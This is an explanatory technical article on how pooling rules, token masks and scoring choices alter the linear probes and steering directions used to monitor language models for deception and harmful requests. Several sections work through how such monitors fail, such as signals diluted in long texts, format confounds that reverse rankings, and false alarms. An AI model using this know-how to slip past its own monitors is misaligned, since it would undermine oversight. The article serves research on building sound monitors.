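# How Pooling and Readout Choices Change the Concept Directions Used to Monitor Language Models

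## Concept directions, probes and the choice of tokens

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which can hold clues to properties that are hard to judge from the words alone, such as whether a reply is deceptive. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to detect such a property. Probes need little extra computation, because the model produces the numbers anyway. Google DeepMind already runs them on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

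Models split text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Suppose a chatbot replies, "I did not see who broke your vase yesterday." If each word and the full stop count as one token, the reply has ten tokens, and the model produces one vector for each, with several thousand entries. A deception monitor has to return a single number, so its designer must decide which of the ten vectors to use and how to combine them. Reasonable designers may make different choices.

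### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Most large language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a transformer as a set of columns, one for each token, with 12 to 96 or more blocks stacked in each column. Each block, or layer, adds to the token's vector and passes the result up. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs. Many papers call the running sum across layers the residual stream.

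The columns exchange information through attention, which mixes the vectors of other tokens into the current one. In models that generate text from left to right, attention is causal, meaning that the computation at each token uses only that token and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" means the chicken. If "wide" replaces "tired", "it" means the road. Both adjectives come after "it", so a causal model's vectors for "it" are the same in both sentences at every layer.

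The ten vectors of the vase reply are unequal in the same way. The vector for the full stop can draw on the question and the whole reply, while the vector for "I" can draw only on the question. The first token of a text has no context. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), which compares 19 ways to combine token vectors on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, found that token uniformly weak.

The last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text, but it is not necessarily a good summary of it. Agarwal points out that BERT, an older kind of model, has a special position that training prepares for classifying a whole sequence. Generative models have no such position and are trained to predict the next token, so the last hidden state may lack information that this prediction does not need.

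Causal attention also makes it possible to isolate the effect of earlier text on hidden states. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same unfinished reply, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", under two system prompts (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation). One described the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. The replies are identical to the byte, so any difference between their hidden states must come from the earlier text.

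### Directions, probes and steering vectors

To find a concept, researchers collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, reduce each text to one vector, and look for a direction, called the concept direction, that separates the two groups. This direction is an estimate that depends on the examples, the layer and the tokens as well as on the model.

The simplest estimator is the difference of means. If $\mu_+$ is the average vector of the examples with the property and $\mu_-$ the average of those without it, then

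$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Some papers call the result the mass-mean direction, or DiffMean. With matched pairs, such as the two Pluto conversations, the subtraction cancels whatever each pair has in common.

A linear probe turns a hidden state $h$ into a score by multiplying it with the direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products:

$$s(h) = w^\top h + b$$

The constant $b$ shifts every score by the same amount and leaves their order alone.

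Logistic regression instead chooses $w$ and $b$ so that the scores, converted into probabilities, fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Unlike the difference of means, it accounts for the spread within each class. Two classes may have different averages along an axis and still overlap heavily because the examples within each class vary so much along it, and logistic regression can give such an axis less weight. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Logistic regression then estimates $\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, the difference of means corrected by the covariance within the classes, and no other score separates the classes better. In practice, a hidden state often has more dimensions than there are training examples, so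 many directions can separate the training data perfectly, and the penalty helps determine which one logistic regression finds.

A direction can also serve to change what a model does. In that role it is a steering vector, and the usual operation, in the notation of Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A direction that detects a concept well need not steer well.

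### Measuring a probe's errors

The standard measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score examples without the property higher.

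AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it allows comparisons between probes whose raw scores are on different scales. These scales can differ greatly. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 for a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 for a Gemma model.

A monitor in use also needs a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a false positive rate of 1 per cent produces about a hundred false alarms for every harmful request. This helps to explain why Kramár and colleagues give the heaviest weight to false alarms on benign, unrelated prompts when they set their thresholds. Two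 probes with the same AUROC may perform differently at a threshold that keeps false alarms to a number the operator can handle.

### From many vectors to one

Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the hidden states of the tokens that count. Last-token pooling keeps only the final one:

$$\bar h_{\text{last}} = h_n$$

Mean pooling averages them:

$$\bar h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j$$

Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate $k$ separately, so the result may match no single token:

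$$(\bar h_{\text{max}})_k = \max_j \,(h_j)_k$$

A further option is a weighted average whose weights the probe learns from data, known as attention pooling.

The same rules apply to scores. A monitor can score every token and then report the last score, the mean or the maximum. For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average of the token vectors, but the order usually matters when taking the maximum.

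The choice of pooling can change which of two replies looks more deceptive. In an invented example, a deception probe gives the ten tokens of the vase reply the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 1.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.3, with the peak at "broke". The last score is −0.3, the mean is 0.4 and the maximum is 1.4. A second reply scores 0.6 on every token, so it looks more deceptive than the first by the last token or the mean, but less deceptive by the maximum. Adjusting the threshold cannot remove this disagreement, because the replies are ranked in a different order.

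Each rule has a known weakness. The last token may be punctuation, which *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) offers as one explanation for its finding that mean pooling produced better steering vectors for a language than the last token did. The mean dilutes a signal that sits in a few words. It also mixes hidden states computed with unequal amounts of context, a problem that Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, trace to causal attention. The maximum preserves a brief signal, but it is more likely to pick up a stray one as the text gets longer.

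Experiments have not found one rule that works best in general. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested all three rules on sentences from company reports and news articles. Their most accurate probe for environmental content used the last token and was 95.1 per cent accurate. The best probes for social and governance content used the maximum and were 92.2 and 86.4 per cent accurate, respectively. Such figures have margins of error of a point or more, so small differences between rules are weak evidence that one is better. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token worked better than the maximum for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models.

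### Tokens that nobody typed

A chat model receives each message wrapped in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that show where a turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. *Breaking the Block* (2025) lists these tokens for two model families. Llama models have tokens that open and close a header around the speaker's role, and another that ends the turn. Qwen models have tokens that mark the start and end of each message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such tokens as structural delimiters without meaning of their own.

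The marker at the end of a user's turn is the same token in every conversation, but its hidden state can contain information from the entire request. If the chat template's tokens are included, "the last token" may be this marker. Otherwise, it is the user's final word or punctuation mark. Two papers can therefore both report last-token pooling but have used different positions.

Template tokens mostly dilute the signal when activations are averaged across tokens. Bajwa and Poesio reused a dataset of high-stakes and low-stakes requests from earlier work and found that template tokens made up 53 per cent of the tokens in a training example. In one low-stakes request, for help designing a park, only 19 of 50 tokens came from the user's message. The earlier work had kept the template tokens, but Bajwa and Poesio dropped them because they were identical in both classes and weakened the pooled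 signal. Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by using raw text with no template, but that isn't possible with a deployed chat model.

### Four places where someone chooses tokens

The token mask determines which tokens can be used. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio allowed only the assistant's unfinished reply, 7 of 56 tokens in the Pluto example, because the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive" and would reveal the label. For high-stakes requests, they allowed every word of the user's message, reasoning that the stakes are a property of the whole situation. For sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false claim, they again used only the reply. Masking the system prompt doesn't fully exclude its influence, because attention can carry information about the word "deceptive" into the hidden states of the reply. A probe may then detect that instruction instead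 of an intention to deceive.

The pooling rule used to fit a concept direction affects the direction. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) computed difference-of-means directions on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from all tokens, the last token, the last five or ten tokens, and the words of the question alone. How well these choices worked depended on the dataset. On one dataset, the last few tokens and the question's own words often matched the last token at middle layers, and sometimes did slightly better. On the other, they were less stable and often did worse, especially with Qwen.

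When the monitor runs, a scoring rule combines the token scores into one, and this rule can differ from the one used in fitting. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested learns its direction from the mean over all tokens, but its final score is the highest value of a moving average. This leaves the direction unchanged but gives a short burst of suspicious text much more weight than the mean would.

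Steering also requires choosing the token positions at which to add the vector, and a steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing them. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) computes its vectors from the mean over a response but adds them at each step of generation. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) takes its directions from the last token of the prompt and compares four places to add them. It also measures the strength at which most outputs start to break down. On a Llama model, that strength was 80 when the vector was added to the last prompt token alone or to every output token, 5 when it was added to every prompt token, and 3 when it was added to all tokens.

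Papers often report only one of these four choices. The phrase "mean-pooled probe", for example, may describe how the researchers fitted the direction, how they scored new texts, or both, and it doesn't specify the mask. Agarwal similarly complains that published work on steering typically uses one pooling rule without trying others, and that because datasets and layers also differ between papers, nobody can tell how much of a reported gain comes from the pooling.

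The readout is the full procedure that turns hidden states into a score. It consists of the layer, the token mask, the pooling rule, the direction and the scoring rule. When a monitor flags the vase reply as deceptive, that result depends on each of these choices as well as on the model and the text, so another reasonable choice of tokens might change it.

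## Why pooling changes a direction

Two pooling rules can give different concept directions for the same model, layer and texts. This happens when the two classes of examples differ in one way at some tokens and in another way at others.

### Differences at each position

Take a set of texts that all have $n$ tokens, and let $d_j$ be the difference of means computed from the hidden states at position $j$ alone. Last-token pooling then gives the direction

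$$w_{\text{last}} = d_n$$

Mean pooling averages over the positions in each text, and the estimator then averages over texts. The order of these two averages makes no difference, so

$$w_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j$$

The two vectors point the same way only if the average of all the $d_j$ is a positive multiple of $d_n$. This is true if the differences at all positions point in the same direction, or if the parts of the other differences that don't lie along $d_n$ cancel out.

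The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The mean-pooled and last-token differences are guaranteed to point in the same direction when two texts differ only in their last token. Causal attention then makes all their earlier hidden states identical, so every $d_j$ before the last is zero and the mean-pooled difference is $d_n/n$. This vector ranks texts in the same order as $d_n$, but it is shorter, so it is weaker as a steering vector unless it is rescaled.

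The same reasoning applies to chat template tokens. Tokens before the user's message have identical hidden states in both classes, so they shrink the mean-pooled difference without changing its direction. Tokens after the message can both shrink the difference and change its direction. Bajwa and Poesio's reason for dropping template tokens, that they are identical in both classes, therefore holds exactly only for the tokens before the message.

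Whether the differences point the same way at all positions may depend on the model. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes at an evaluation token appended to each text, then applied them without retraining to the end of texts that had no such token. On Gemma-2-2B, a small neural network probe still did much better than chance. On Llama-3.2-3B the transferred probes were near chance, and on Qwen-2.5-3B none was significantly better than chance.

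*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found that steering success across 512 concepts varied greatly depending on which token supplied the direction. The pattern was similar for difference of means, logistic regression and two other estimators, so a single estimator is unlikely to have caused it. The paper mentions that one natural choice is the token where prompts with and without the concept differ most, which is the position with the longest $d_j$ in the notation above. However, $d_j$ may be long because of something other than the concept.

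### How a direction can pick up the format

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, one for the concept and one for format, and each text has ten tokens. In the training data, the examples with the concept also happen to be bulleted lists, while the others are prose. The two groups' hidden states differ only in format at each of the first nine tokens, by (0, 0.5), and only in concept at the last token, by (1, 0).

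The last-token direction is (1, 0), which is the concept alone. The mean-pooled direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{10}(1, 0) + \tfrac{9}{10}(0, 0.5) = (0.1,\ 0.45)$$

The cosine between the two directions is 0.22, so they are close to perpendicular. On the training data, the mean-pooled direction still gives examples with the concept a higher average score, by $0.1^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.21$, but 95 per cent of this gap comes from the format. A test set from the same source would not reveal the problem.

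Now suppose that in new data the examples without the concept are the bulleted lists instead. The mean-pooled difference becomes (0.1, −0.45), and the gap in scores is $0.1^2 - 0.45^2 = -0.19$, so the mean-pooled probe ranks the classes backwards. The last-token direction, read at the last token, is unaffected. Real deception probes can also reverse when the set of averaged tokens changes.

The pooling rule used in fitting and the scoring rule both contribute to this failure, as the gaps for all four combinations show:

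| Direction fitted on | Score read from | Gap on training data | Gap with format reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 1 | 1 |
| Last token | Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | Last token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.21 | −0.19 |

Only the sign of the gap is comparable between rows, because the two directions have different lengths. The ranking reverses only when both fitting and scoring use the mean. The mean-pooled direction includes the format, but this does not affect the ranking at the last token, because the format does not vary there.

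Mean pooling can also be the safer choice. If the first nine tokens in the example instead carried the concept and the last one carried the format, the last-token direction would be pure format and the mean-pooled direction would be mostly concept. This could happen if, say, only one class's texts end in a full stop.

### Spread within each class

Pooling also changes how much the examples vary within each class, which can change the direction that logistic regression finds even if the difference of means stays the same.

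Let $C_{jk}$ be the within-class covariance between the hidden states at positions $j$ and $k$. The within-class covariance of the mean-pooled vectors is

$$\Sigma_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{jk}$$

Averaging over $n$ tokens reduces the variance that is independent from token to token, such as the effect of the particular word, by a factor of $n$, but leaves unchanged the variance that all the tokens of a text share, such as the effect of its topic. It therefore changes the relative spread along different axes as well as the total spread.

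Suppose the mean hidden states of two classes differ by (1, 1) at each of ten token positions. The difference of means is then (1, 1) whether we use the last token or average over all ten. Within each class, the hidden states vary independently from token to token along the first axis, with a variance of 10, and only from text to text along the second, with a variance of 1. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, logistic regression divides each entry of the difference by the variance along that axis, because the two axes are uncorrelated. At the last token this gives (0.1, 1), which puts little weight on the first axis. Mean pooling reduces the first variance to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so logistic regression gives (1, 1). The cosine between these two logistic regression directions is 0.77, although the difference of means did not change.

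In practice the correction for covariance can turn a direction a long way. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ limits the correction. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means. In their three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, directions with a strong correction had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. Those experiments used the last token, so they do not measure the effect of pooling, but they do show how much a change in the spread could matter.

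The formula also suggests that if mean pooling reduces $\Sigma_W$ and the researcher keeps the same penalty $\lambda$, the correction becomes weaker and the direction moves towards the difference of means. Researchers comparing pooling rules should therefore tune $\lambda$ separately for each rule.

### Averaging vectors and averaging scores

Averaging the vectors and averaging the scores are equivalent for a linear probe because its fixed direction can be moved outside the sum:

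$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(w^\top h_j + b\right) = w^\top\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j\right) + b$$

This equality is useful because token scores can show which parts of a text produce a high average. Bajwa and Poesio score every token and then average, so they can display the scores as a heat map over the text. They also standardise each dimension with a fixed mean and standard deviation, which preserves the equality because every token gets the same linear transformation. The equality also holds for a weighted average if the vectors and the scores get the same weights.

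For a fixed linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged vector, but the choice of training examples can still change the direction. A researcher can fit logistic regression on one averaged vector per text, or on every token as a separate example with its text's label. The second method gives long texts more weight and penalises the probe for scoring neutral-looking tokens as neutral, so the two methods usually produce different directions. Kramár and colleagues train their basic linear probe on the mean of its token scores, which is equivalent to fitting it on averaged vectors.

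"Max pooling" can mean taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens and then scoring the pooled vector, or scoring each token and taking the highest score. These two readouts can give different results, and neither is always higher. For example, if two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pooled vector is (1, 1). Along the direction (1, 1), the pooled vector scores 2 and the highest token score is 1. Along (1, −1), the pooled vector scores 0 and the highest token score is still 1.

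Scaling vectors to unit length also changes the score, and the effect depends on whether the scaling comes before or after averaging. For token vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the concept direction (1, 0), the mean raw score is 1.5. Averaging the vectors and then scaling the result gives 0.95, while scaling each vector first gives a mean score of 0.5. Scaling first gives long and short vectors equal weight, which changes the direction of the average. Scaling afterwards keeps that direction but divides each text's score by the length of its average vector. That length varies between texts, so their ranking can change. A direction fitted on scaled vectors may therefore behave differently on raw ones.

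With a non-linear probe, averaging before or after applying the probe can give different results. Suppose a probe replaces negative values with zero, as many neural networks do, and two tokens have values of −2 and 2 before this step. Averaging after this step gives 1, while averaging before it gives 0. Kramár and colleagues' formula for their neural-network probe averages the outputs for the separate tokens. Applying the network once to the average vector would give a different monitor, even with the same weights.

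The average vector also contains less information than the token vectors. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, point out that two texts can have the same average even though their token vectors are spread out differently. A linear probe on the average gives such texts the same score, whatever its direction. It can also give a calm text with one alarming sentence the same score as a text that is mildly suspicious throughout.

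### The effect of length

Longer texts can change a monitor's results even if its direction stays the same. Suppose that 50 tokens of a text score 5 each and the rest score 0. The mean score is 0.5 if the text has 500 tokens and 0.0005 if it has 500,000, so a threshold of 0.25 would flag only the shorter text.

Lowering the threshold for long texts only partly helps, because the scores of harmless texts also vary. Suppose that every token score also has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the text's length, but it divides the signal by the full length. At 500 tokens, the signal is 11 times the standard deviation of the mean. At 500,000 tokens, the signal is only about a third of that standard deviation, and the AUROC for telling apart texts with and without the 50 tokens is about 0.60. Real texts also differ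 in topic and style, and averaging more tokens does not remove differences that run through a whole text.

The maximum does not dilute a signal, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If harmless token scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, a single token exceeds 4 with a probability of about $p = 0.00003$. The probability that at least one of $n$ tokens does so is

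$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

This is about 3 per cent at 1,000 tokens and 96 per cent at 100,000.

Treating token scores as independent is a simplification, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. High scores therefore tend to cluster, which reduces the number of separate chances for a false alarm. If each run of ten tokens had exactly the same score, the false alarm rate at 100,000 tokens would be 27 per cent instead of 96 per cent. Real scores may also have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would push the rate back up. Measuring the actual rate requires running the monitor on harmless texts as long as those it will be used on.

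Under the same assumptions, raising the threshold from 4 to about 5 would bring the false alarm rate at 100,000 tokens back to 3 per cent. A burst of 50 tokens with an average score of 5 would still almost certainly contain a token above the new threshold. The maximum is therefore much better than the mean at detecting a short, strong signal in a very long text, but worse at detecting weak evidence spread over many tokens.

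A compromise between mean and max pooling is to average over a short window, slide the window along the text and report the highest average. Kramár and colleagues use a version of this with ten-token windows for probes that must handle very long prompts. If the noise is independent across tokens with a standard deviation of 1, a plain average over ten tokens reduces that to 0.32. A burst that fills the window keeps its full score, but a single token that scores 5 among neighbours at 0 gives an average of only 0.5. The best window length therefore depends on how long the suspicious passages are.

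Last-token pooling does not sum over tokens, so it avoids both length effects. It works on a long text only if the model has carried the evidence forward to the last position.

A difference in text length between the classes can also distort a direction or a test. The highest of 100 independent standard normal scores is 2.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2. A class of longer texts will therefore tend to get higher maximum scores even if none of its tokens has the property. For some concepts, Agarwal built matched pairs by rewriting passages and kept the two versions within 25 tokens of each other in length, so that pooled scores would not separate the classes by length.

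### Tokens with very large vectors

An average counts every token equally, but a few tokens have hidden states so large that they dominate it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. Such large values appeared in only two dimensions, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they appeared only at the starting token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also appeared at words such as "and" and "of".

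These values hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages over 100 texts, the two LLaMA2 models performed as well as before, but setting them to zero ruined performance. The models seem to use them as constants. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, from a particular layer onwards, the first token in Qwen3-4B has a hidden state hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. Its direction was almost the same for every input, even though this model does not add a special starting token.

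*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of the starting token's vector grew by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in six models, typically within the first few layers. The paper also proves that one such token forces the vectors of a text to lie close to a single line. If $M$ is the squared length of that token's vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length lies along one axis.

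If a text has 100 tokens and the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, the sum of the other 99 vectors is less than a tenth as long as the first, even if they all point the same way. The first token's vector, which is nearly the same in every text, then largely determines the mean-pooled vector.

A difference of means removes much of this because the subtraction cancels whatever the two classes share. The cancellation is incomplete if the classes differ in text length. In the example above, the first token adds a vector 10 times as large as an ordinary token vector to the mean of a 100-token text, but only 5 times as large to the mean of a 200-token text. If one class contains the shorter texts and the other the longer ones, the subtraction leaves a vector 5 times as large as an ordinary token vector that is unrelated to the concept.

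The values also vary slightly, and they are so large that even slight variation matters. Across the 100 texts, the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of 141. Mean pooling over 100 tokens divides this by 100, but the resulting 1.4 is still seven times the median magnitude in an ordinary hidden state. Standardising each dimension reduces the influence of such an entry.

In LLaMA2-7B, one of the two large entries is positive and the other is negative. Max pooling always picks up the positive entry and never the negative one, so its output is nearly constant in one dimension and behaves normally in the other. Scaling mean-pooled vectors to unit length makes the problem worse, because every text ends up close to the same point. Before scaling their vectors, Wang and colleagues clip extreme values at the 95th percentile of absolute values.

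Last-token pooling excludes the massive values at the first token, but it can still include those at a full stop. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop is one of the positions with massive values, and it is often the last token of a single-sentence text. The token's other dimensions may still describe the sentence, but an estimator that is sensitive to scale could miss them.

If only the first token has a very large hidden state, excluding it from the mask is an easy fix, and a mask that covers only the assistant's reply does this automatically. This is not enough for every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, while in the Gemma family the role of the starting token varied with the model's generation and size. Measuring the length of the hidden state at each position in the probe's layer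 shows which tokens to exclude.

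## What text-embedding research found about pooling

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. A search engine, for example, can compare a query's embedding with stored document embeddings and return the closest matches. Anyone who builds an embedding model from a transformer has to choose a pooling rule. Embedding researchers were already comparing these rules in 2019, so designers of monitors can draw on several years of experiments.

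### Early comparisons

BERT originally compared two sentences by processing them together. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs of the model, or 65 hours on one graphics processor. They trained BERT to give each sentence its own vector, which cut the time to about five seconds.

In BERT, attention runs in both directions, so every token's vector can draw on the whole text. This includes the special token at the start, whose vector many people used as an embedding. Reimers and Gurevych compared it with the mean and the maximum. They measured how well the cosine between two sentence vectors matched human ratings of similarity, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement:

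| Training | Mean | Special token | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 0.46 | 0.17 | not reported |
| Trained to classify the logical relation between two sentences | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Trained on similarity ratings | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Training made both the mean and the special token work, and the gap of 0.3 between them almost disappeared. The first row uses a different part of the benchmark from the other two, but this can hardly explain the change. The maximum did well after one kind of training and badly after the other.

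Reimers and Gurevych also fitted logistic regression to vectors from BERT without further training, for seven classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews. Average accuracy was 84.9 per cent with the mean and 84.7 per cent with the special token. Their explanation is that cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, whereas logistic regression can weight some more than others. A large gap between pooling rules in a similarity test may therefore shrink or disappear for a fitted probe. However, the training and test examples for each task came from the same dataset, so the two probes might still behave differently on new kinds of text.

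Generative models posed a new problem, because causal attention gives early tokens less context. Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, proposed an average that gives later tokens more weight:

$$\bar h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j h_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{j}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}$$

One pooling method takes a weighted mean that gives later tokens more weight. In a ten-token text, the last token gets 18 per cent of the weight and the first gets 2 per cent. After fine-tuning, this method beat both last-token pooling and the plain mean on a model with 125 million parameters. Its lead over the plain mean was larger on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

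Another way around causal attention is to give the model the text twice, so that every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. Springer and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues cite, found that this improves embeddings.

When a generative model has not been trained to produce embeddings, the best pooling rule can depend on the prompt. *ReverseEOL* (2026) found that the last token beat both the mean and the weighted mean when the prompt asked the model to sum up a text in one word. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite for embeddings used to judge transcripts, with Qwen3.5-27B scoring 59 per cent with the last token and at least 74 per cent with every other rule. A likely reason is that a model asked for a one-word summary has to summarise the text to predict the next word, while a model that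 has just read an ordinary sentence may need to do little more than guess how the next one begins.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found that last-token pooling was unstable in causal models, while mean and max pooling gave similar results across model families.

Some developers let the model learn its own pooling, as in NV-Embed, which adds a trained attention layer to do this, according to *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026). The extra parameters do not always help. In *EmbeddingGemma*, Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model with four pooling rules and tested it on more than 100 tasks. Averaged over types of task, mean pooling scored 53.6, while first-token, last-token and learned attention pooling scored between 52.6 and 53.1. On retrieval, however, mean pooling scored 60.2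 and the best of the other rules scored 61.7.

### What current embedding models use

Several of Google's recent embedding models start from a generative model, let attention run in both directions, and average the token vectors. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) justifies averaging by citing earlier evidence that simple pooling works well when developers adapt a model to a new use. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps this design and also handles images, audio and video. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, October 2026) applies the design to a Gemma 4 model, without a separate training stage to adapt the model to two-way attention and mean pooling.

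*Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) keeps causal attention instead. It appends an end-of-sequence token to the text and uses that token's hidden state in the last layer. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes the same pairing in the models it examines. The causal models use an end token, while those with attention in both directions, including the 8-billion-parameter llama-embed-nemotron, use the mean.

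Both designs depend on training that acts on the pooled vector. The usual method is contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes other vectors apart. In a batch of $B$ queries, each with a matching document, a simplified form of the loss that Shanbhogue and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q_i,\,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\cos(q_i,\,p_j)/\tau}}$$

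Here $q_i$ is the embedding of query $i$, $p_i$ is the embedding of its matching document, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as the query gets closer to its own document relative to the others. Because $q_i$ and $p_i$ come from averages over tokens, training adjusts the token vectors to make their average more useful. In a model that uses an end token, the same kind of training improves that token's vector.

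### Averaging over generated tokens

The models above embed text that someone else wrote. Wang and colleagues studied a model's hidden states while it writes, which is closer to monitoring a chatbot's replies. They used Qwen3-14B without any embedding training. In the main experiment, they gave it 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia without the images, asked it to imagine each scene, and recorded the final-layer hidden states of the first 128 tokens it generated.

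To judge a pooling rule, they tested whether captions of similar-looking images got similar vectors. Let $u_i$ be the pooled vector for caption $i$, and let $v_i$ be the vector that DINOv2, an image model, produces for the matching image. The similarities between all pairs form two tables, which mathematicians call kernels:

$$K_{ij} = u_i^\top u_j, \qquad L_{ij} = v_i^\top v_j$$

If images 3 and 8 both show lighthouses, $L_{38}$ should be high, and a good pooling rule should make $K_{38}$ high as well. Kernel alignment measures the agreement between the two tables:

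$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle \tilde K, \tilde L\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle \tilde K, \tilde K\rangle\,\langle \tilde L, \tilde L\rangle}}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The tilde marks a table that has been corrected by ignoring each item's similarity to itself and subtracting row and column averages. Like a correlation, the result is at most 1, and it is close to 0 for unrelated tables. Without the full correction, the measure can be high even for unrelated data when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few examples.

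The mean of the generated tokens had an alignment of 0.410, compared with 0.351 for the maximum, 0.293 for an average weighted by the model's attention, and 0.291 for the best single token. The mean of the prompt tokens had an alignment of 0.184, about the same as the best single tokens near the end of the prompt.

The last generated token did especially badly in a separate test. For each caption, Wang and colleagues found the ten captions with the closest vectors and checked how many of their images were also among the ten closest to the original caption's image. The overlap was 12.1 per cent with the mean of the generated tokens, 7.8 per cent with the mean of the caption, 6.2 per cent with the caption's last token, and 2.9 per cent with the last generated token. Chance would give about 1 per cent. The cut-off after 128 tokens may partly explain the last generated token's low score, since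 it can fall anywhere in a sentence, and one of the published examples ends on the word "Now".

Wang and colleagues also divided each generation into thirds and averaged the hidden states within each third. Mixtures of the three vectors aligned better with the reference vectors than any one of them did. The same held for maths and science problems, where the reference vectors came from correct solutions, and for protein names, where they came from the proteins' structures.

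Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging raises the alignment score even when the vectors have nothing to do with the images. They shuffled the pairs so that each caption went with the wrong image, and alignment fell to the level of unrelated data. They also compared the mean with copies of itself that had random noise added. The mean aligned better than the noisy copies when the pairs were correct, but not when they were shuffled.

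The control shows that the gain depends on a real match between text and image, but it doesn't show what causes the gain. Different tokens may hold different information about the scene, or they may all hold the same information plus noise, which averaging reduces. Shuffling the pairs would remove the gain in either case. A different experiment provides better evidence for the first explanation. When the model described separate parts of the same image, a mixture of the resulting vectors aligned better with the image than any single one did.

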